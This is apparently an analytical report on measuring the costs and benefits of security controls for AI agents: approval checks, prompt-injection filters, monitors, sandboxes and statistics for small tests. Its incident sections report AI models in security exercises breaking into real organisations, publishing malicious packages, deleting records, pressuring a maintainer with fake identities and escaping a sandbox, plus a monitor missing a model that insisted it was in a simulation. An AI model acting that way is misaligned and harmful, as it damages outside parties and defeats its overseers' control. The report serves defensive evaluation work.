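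The runs are short because developers usually fix the sequence of tasks in advance, as they did in 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it does so in a sandbox, with automatic tests of its work.

Short runs also make other controls more practical. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions has a 10% chance of interrupting a ten-step run and a 39% chance of interrupting a 50-step run. At the earlier estimate of 50 cents per approval, one approval every ten steps costs about 5 cents per step, although reading ten steps carefully would take more than 30 seconds and therefore cost more.

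### Delay and running costs

Of the 53 respondents who answered a question about delay, 66% said their agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had set no limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams can run their agents in the background, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches.

The latency budget rules out few automatic controls for most of these agents. AgentSentry, for example, adds 21 seconds, which would lengthen a five-minute task by 7%. The other five teams need immediate responses. Two of them build voice agents, and delay was their main difficulty in deployment. A filter that reasons for several seconds would make conversation with those agents impossible.

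Interviewed teams also said the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. The exceptions were teams with very high volumes, such as one that trained its own model for infrastructure maintenance and runs it on GPUs the company already had. The other teams could probably afford a second model to check every action.

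### How the teams handle security

Pan and colleagues found that the interviewed teams put the quality of an agent's work before security. When survey respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. The teams may be neglecting security, or they may have already removed most of the danger by limiting what their agents can do.

The interviews give some support to the second explanation. One agent that investigates outages writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another agent has the same access rights as the person using it. Several coding agents work in a sandbox, and their changes must pass fixed checks before they reach production. About half of the surveyed agents serve only their organisation's employees, which fits the six agencies' advice to begin with low-risk tasks.

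In five of the 20 cases, the security and compliance requirements of older systems reduced what the agent could do or where the team could use it. The researchers don't estimate how much work was lost.

Data protection looks weaker. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieve confidential data, and 17 of the 20 interviewed teams use closed models. Teams rely on contracts that forbid the provider from training on their data, even in a case involving medical records. A ban on training doesn't by itself stop the provider from storing the text. The few teams that used open models chose them for high volumes or because regulation prevented them from sharing the data.

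All these answers are the teams' own descriptions of their systems, which the researchers have not yet audited. A team may mistakenly believe that its agent is read-only or that its sandbox has no internet connection.

### What has changed since 2025

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Pan and colleagues treat their figures as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

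Usage logs don't rely on people to describe their own practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

In the logs, supervision also varied with experience. New users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. People who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up, so experience may not be the whole cause.

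Watching is a reasonable substitute for approval when the user can undo a mistake. It doesn't help with a deleted database, because the user interrupts too late. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of tool calls made through its API, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would cost an average of 0.4 cents per action.

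Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, so the ten-step figure probably overstates how closely people supervise coding agents now. Supervision of agents that follow a fixed business process may have changed much less.

### Anthropic's misconfigured security exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

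All four occurred in exercises that the same outside partner had built. In each exercise, a model had between 10 and 34 hours to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, which is normal in such tests.

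The damage varied between incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

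Anthropic believes that working network isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The exercises were meant to run offline, so isolation would have blocked no legitimate work. The only extra step would have been checking that the isolation worked, which Boundary-Bench's developers did with automatic probes before every run. A probe that tries to reach an outside address, and cancels the run if it succeeds, takes seconds.

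The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. A sentence stating the limits would have been easy to add, but it might not have been enough. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

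Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents from July. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the checker in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode checker.

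### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but without any fault in its network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also draws this contrast, explaining that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools.

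AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models, again without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

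AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The main known consequence is therefore the staff time spent on work such as the investigation, the clean-up with GitHub and an audit of past tests.

AISI ran this evaluation without the detailed network limits it used in all its others, and without a monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. A list of approved domains might not have been enough, because an agent that downloads tools may well need GitHub, where much of the activity took place. A proxy that allowed downloads but blocked posts and uploads would have been more useful, but it would have taken longer to set up and made the test less like a real attack.

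Live monitoring would probably have been cheap. If each run took 2,000 actions and each check cost 1 cent, as in the coding example, checking all 122 runs would have cost about $2,400. Five people investigating for two weeks at $59 an hour would have cost about $24,000. The number of actions and the team size are assumptions, but they would have to be far off for monitoring to cost more than the investigation.

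AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A new model can therefore change which controls are worthwhile even if it has the same permissions as the previous one.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had to go beyond their task. He contrasts it with a containment failure at OpenAI, also in July, in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, and narrower permissions inside a sandbox help less if a model can break out. The OpenAI case also qualifies the earlier point that operating-system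 limits hold however a model behaves, since they hold only while the software enforcing them has no flaw the agent can find.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The exchange traced the theft to a series of intrusions that included a fake job interview and the use of an internal AI tool (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*). The attackers compromised two software engineers' computers before using a third engineer's to take the money, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

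Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed by the newspaper, says the attackers used the AI tool on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. He argues that no other step in the attack needed a model, and he lists an overly broad permission to deploy software among the weaknesses. The tool seems to have been a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. If the attackers' requests came from a real employee's account, a prompt-injection filter might not have flagged them.

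Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, has said that overly broad access rights, granted while the company introduced AI tools, may have contributed to the $6.3 billion hack. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that the final technical cause is still unknown and that issuers of the stolen tokens have frozen about $2.85 billion, so the eventual loss may be well below $6.3 billion.

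Binance probably lacked least-privilege controls. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is now restricting staff to the information their jobs require, adding sandboxes to company devices and inviting three outside firms to audit it. Restricting access slows work and leads to more access requests, which is presumably why the company had loosened permissions earlier.

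Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which he says "costs nothing". The software may be free, but Anthropic rates virtual machines as the option that takes the most effort to set up for Claude Code. At $59 an hour, two hours of set-up for each of 1,000 engineers would cost $118,000, which is still far less than the amount stolen.

| Incident | Access the agent or attacker had | Missing or faulty control | Likely price of the control | Loss |
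|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercises | Open internet by mistake, with safeguards off | Network isolation that someone had tested | Seconds per run | Break-ins, copied data and deleted records at outside organisations |
| AISI's tests | Open internet on purpose, with safeguards off | Limits on outgoing requests, and live monitoring | Set-up work, less realistic tests and perhaps 1 cent per action | No known harm, but considerable staff time |
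| Binance | An internal AI tool and broad deployment rights | Least privilege, and separate machines for unfamiliar code | Slower work and some set-up | About $6.3 billion, of which issuers have frozen $2.85 billion |

### Why incidents don't give a probability

Organisations rarely publish harmless failures and can't publish those they never noticed. Staff may also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who ran software from a fake employer on a company laptop must admit to job hunting in order to report it. He suggests that organisations promise in advance not to punish staff who make such reports.

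Anthropic and AISI are unusual because they also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, but their rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 12.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The conditions also differed, because AISI gave every agent internet access and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. The choice of model also mattered, with Mythos 5 accounting for nine of the ten runs AISI counted (out of 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol for one (out of 35). The other five models had none in 44 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%. The runs were also not independent, because later agents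 found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Neither rate applies to an ordinary deployment, where safeguards are on and nobody has asked the agent to attack anything. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the scan or Claude could have failed to recognise other incidents, and Anthropic's first review had missed an entire set of transcripts with internet access.

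A single incident can also give the wrong idea of how a model behaves. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's observation in July that only the most recent model had recognised a real target and stopped, along with its warning against drawing conclusions from isolated cases. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they were biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

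Incidents do provide a realistic value for L, which an operator can use to calculate how much a control must lower the probability of a loss to justify its cost. Suppose a second engineer spends five minutes reviewing each software deployment, using a separate computer so that an attacker can't approve their own change. At $59 an hour and 1,000 deployments a day, this costs about $1.8 million a year. For a company that could lose $6.3 billion, the review is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by more than 1 in 3,500. A company with 20 deployments a day and at most $1 million to lose would spend about $36,000 a year, and the review would have to lower the probability by at least 3.6 percentage points.

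## How a deployment can measure its own trade-offs

Incidents can give an operator a realistic figure for the loss, but the other terms in the expected-loss rule depend on the operator's own tasks and traffic. Published error rates are a poor substitute for measuring them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a prompt-injection filter that had an F1 score above 0.98 on data similar to its training data, but blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

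### The procedure

An operator can measure any control in five steps:

1. Run the deployment without the control and record the results. This baseline matters because the model may already refuse most attacks, as Llama 3 did in the earlier test where adding Llama Guard reduced attack success only from 24% to 23%.
2. Add one control at a time, then test the combination, since the errors of different controls overlap.
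3. Use the deployment's own tasks and traffic. Real attacks are rare, so the operator also has to write some.
4. Give every setting the same tasks and compare the results task by task.
5. Report five figures together: harm prevented (the baseline rate of harm minus the rate with the control), false block rate, task success, delay and cost per completed task.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the comparison in step 4 because some tasks are hard under any setting, and comparing task by task removes that source of noise. If results under the two settings have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many tasks for the same precision.

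Describing delay takes at least two figures, the median and the 95th or 99th percentile. For agents, *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also counts the time that tools take to run. High percentiles take a lot of data to estimate accurately. In a sample of 1,000 requests, only ten are slower than the estimated 99th percentile, so the true percentile of that estimate could be anywhere from the 98.4th to the 99.6th. The operator should time whole requests, because adding the filter's 99th percentile to the model's does not give the 99th percentile for the system.

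### Why to count completed tasks

Measuring time per attempt can make a harmful control look beneficial, because it ignores whether the agent completes the task. In the AgentDojo tests under attack, PIGuard cut the time per attempt from 11.5 to 6.7 seconds, but the agent completed only 11% of tasks instead of 33%. The time per completed task therefore rose from 35 to 61 seconds.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the better measure as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. It is infinite if the agent never succeeds. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, the cost per attempt rose less for GPT-5.6 Luna (16%) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (29%), but the cost per completed task rose more for Luna (55%, from 21 to 32 cents) than for Sol (46%).

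An operator pays for failed runs as well as completed ones, so the cost per completed task includes both. Some researchers leave failed runs out of their cost figures. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) excludes them and reports them separately because a failed run delivers nothing. In that study, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. If those were averages and one run in five failed, the input-token cost per completed task would be 56% higher than the figure for completed runs alone.

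The measure also depends on a reliable test of whether a task was completed. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) advises basing that test on evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and reporting conditions such as the token budget along with the cost.

Cost per completed task is an average, so it can't settle whether to spend more. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, calculated what happens when a coding agent may retry failed tasks, which is one way to recover work lost to a control. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions were much more expensive than that average:

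| Attempt | Cost per additional completed task |
|---|---|
| Second | $3.02 |
| Third | $6.96 |
| Fourth | $10.14 |

An operator who values a completed task at $20 should allow all four attempts. At $5, it should stop after two.

### Reading a frontier plot

A frontier plot shows each setting as a point, with one measure on each axis. A setting is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. No set of priorities justifies choosing a dominated setting. The remaining settings form the frontier.

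In Davidovich and colleagues' results under the strictest policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 both completed 63.3% of tasks, but one pass through the benchmark cost $30 with Terra and $164 with Opus, so Terra dominates Opus. Only four of the 12 models are on the frontier of cost and tasks completed: Luna, Terra, Sol and Grok 4.5. Moving from Luna to Terra costs about $1.70 per additional completed task, and moving from Terra to Sol costs about $3. Moving from Sol to Grok costs about $100, for a gain of less than one task per pass. That gain could be chance, and Grok dropped off the frontier when the researchers left out the seven impossible tasks.

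One filter can supply several points on the plot. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) prompted a language model in different ways to detect planted instructions. One version detected 11% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, while another detected 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%, so neither was better on both measures. The second version also flagged 91% of one set of ordinary emails, so an operator that handles email would get a very different plot.

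A single combined score hides this choice in its weights, as the earlier ranking of jailbreak filters did. The four weapons filters compared by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues are another example. The cascade of two classifiers dominates the two older systems on compute, serious flaws found and live traffic refused. The final system, which uses a probe, is better than the cascade on compute and flaws but worse on refusals. With each measure scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the final system wins by 0.13 to 0.15 if all three count equally, but the cascade wins by 0.11 to 0.19 if refusals count double.

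The expected-loss rule also combines everything into one number, but its weights are amounts of money that the operator has chosen and can justify. The plot is still worth checking first, because it shows which settings could still be the best choice if those amounts are wrong.

### What small tests can show

If n independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The same rule explains the earlier warning that the true false-alarm rate could be 2.7% even after 110 trials with no false alarms. Forty attempts without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence of security, since the upper bound is still 7.5% by this rule and 8.8% by the formula that *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses.

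None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude Code's auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. But they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, the test is equivalent to 72 independent attempts and the bound is about 4%. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 130 independent attempts and the bound is 2.3%. These results aren't enough to determine which bound is right, because every attempt failed and estimating the correlation requires some to succeed.

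NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. Running the same 72 scenarios more often would improve the estimate for those scenarios but do little to improve the estimate for the wider population, which is the one an operator needs. New scenarios are therefore more useful than repeats. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make the margin of error look a third of its correct size.

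Small samples also leave error rates uncertain. Auto mode's checker missed nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%, which is consistent with a true miss rate from 9% to 30%. If the coding agent's other figures stayed the same, the checker's break-even loss would be between about $2,100 and $2,700, so this uncertainty hardly affects the decision. It would matter more in choosing between two checkers with similar miss rates.

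Comparisons of rare events need even more data. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the oldest version of the weapons filter in 695,000 queries, and one in the final version in 198,000. The final version's rate per query is 73% lower, but the difference could be due to chance. If both versions were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 flaws would have a 22% chance of appearing in the smaller test, and the probability of at most one appearing there would be about 15%. Researchers usually want this probability (the one-sided p-value) to be below 5%, which would have required about 295,000 queries to the final version with still only one flaw found. The calculation also treats all queries alike, although testers differ in skill and often send many variations of one idea.

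### Why most alerts are false

Earlier examples showed that most alerts are false when attacks are rare. A formula gives the share for any attack rate. If a share π of actions is harmful, and a filter detects a share d of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, then

share of true alerts = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies the formula to the two versions of auto mode's checker that Anthropic measured, assuming that 100 out of a million actions are harmful.

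| Filter | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

Even the better version raises 48 false alerts for each true one. For half its alerts to be true, its false block rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%. Confirming such a low rate would take a test of about 36,000 harmless actions with no false blocks.

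The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence of a filter's value. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But at a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of a block.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained an attack. The share of true alerts was 12% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% when they all resembled attacks.

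*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of alerts that are true at a range of attack rates, since operators rarely know the real rate. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. If an operator can pick out a group of actions in which 1 in 100 is harmful, 68% of the two-stage checker's alerts in that group would be true.

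### A plan for the public chatbot

Suppose the product-information chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day and, as before, a bad answer costs $20 and a false block costs $5. The operator is considering two filters, one of which has three possible thresholds. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes would suit a real service of this size.

The operator first records a week of use without any filter, including delay and the cost per resolved question. It then writes 400 different harmful prompts, based on past abuse and published attacks, and runs them with and without each filter. Without a filter, the chatbot gives a bad answer to 120 of the 400, or 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Forty prompts repeated ten times would be quicker to write but much less informative.

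Next, both filters run in shadow mode for a week, which covers weekdays and a weekend. Reviewers read everything the first filter flags at its strictest threshold. The looser thresholds flag only some of the same requests, so one reading covers all three. At 270 flags a day and 30 seconds each, this takes about 16 hours and costs $930. The rival's additional flags need reading as well. If 100 requests a day are harmful, the daily results are:

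| Setting | Bad answers | Harmless requests blocked | Harm prevented | Cost of false blocks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Loose threshold | 20 | 20 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Medium threshold | 10 | 50 | $400 | $250 | $150 |
| Strict threshold | 6 | 190 | $480 | $950 | −$470 |
| Rival filter | 12 | 80 | $360 | $400 | −$40 |

The medium threshold dominates the rival filter. Moving from loose to medium prevents ten more bad answers but adds 30 false blocks. This works out to $15 per bad answer prevented, less than the $20 a bad answer costs. Moving from medium to strict costs $175 per bad answer prevented. The operator should therefore choose medium, unless a bad answer could do far more damage than assumed.

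The number of harmful requests is the least certain input, because measuring it directly would mean reading tens of thousands of ordinary requests. However, the operator doesn't need an exact number to decide whether the medium threshold is worth using, only whether at least 63 requests a day are harmful. If reviewers confirm that 80 of the 270 daily flags are real attacks, the true number is at least 80.

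Before launch, the operator also sets limits for the filter. For example, 95% of answers must begin within one second, and the filter must block no more than 80 harmless requests a day, because 80 false blocks would cancel the $400 benefit.

Finally, the operator turns the filter on for a random half of users. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) calculate how large a test needs to be for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. Detecting a fall in the resolution rate from 80% to 79.5% takes about 101,000 conversations in each group, or about eight days of traffic if a conversation averages four requests. The medium threshold blocks something in only about 1 conversation in 500, too few for this test to measure the damage from false blocks. The test can reveal larger, unexpected side effects, such as customers leaving because answers start more slowly.

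### When to measure again

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, list how often to monitor as an open question. Changes to the system are a more useful trigger than the calendar:

- **A new model, or new instructions for the filter:** repeat the 400 prompts and one day of shadow mode. Retraining a filter also calls for a new threshold. When Shire and Kim trained the same filter five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.
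- **A new tool:** write new attacks and estimate the loss again. A chatbot that can look up orders has customer data to leak. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from one detector, its false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.
- **New data or new users:** repeat the week of shadow mode, for example after adding a product line or a language.
- **An unexplained change in the number of flags:** read a sample. If the medium threshold normally flags 90 to 145 requests a day, a day with 300 could mean an attack or a fault.

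Published results can also go out of date when a control is updated. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the prompt-injection test but before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change those results.

### What resists measurement

No test of this kind can measure the probability of rare, large losses. In the earlier example, a second review of each deployment was worthwhile for a company like Binance if it lowered the yearly probability of a $6.3 billion loss by 1 in 3,500. Showing that the yearly probability is below 1 in 3,500 would take about 10,500 years without such a loss. Operators can still test the parts of the system that limit the damage, for example by checking that backups restore and that a blocked connection fails.

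Any measured attack success rate is temporary because attackers adapt. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode that a researcher reported less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result of zero in 720. The researcher said it worked 80% of the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Against such attackers, the effort needed for a first success is a more useful measure than a success rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the one serious flaw in their final system took 30 hours to find. An operator can compare such a figure with what an attacker would gain.

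Lost trust is hard to measure because the people affected often leave without complaining. A customer blocked once may never return, and an employee may stop using an agent that keeps interrupting. Leaving a small random group of users without the filter for several months would reveal some of this loss, provided the group is large enough to show a difference and the risk to it is acceptable. The comparison would not show trust lost through a public scandal, which affects both groups at once. The $5 for a false block and the $20 for a bad answer are therefore still judgements, and the operator should check whether the decision changes when either figure is several times larger.
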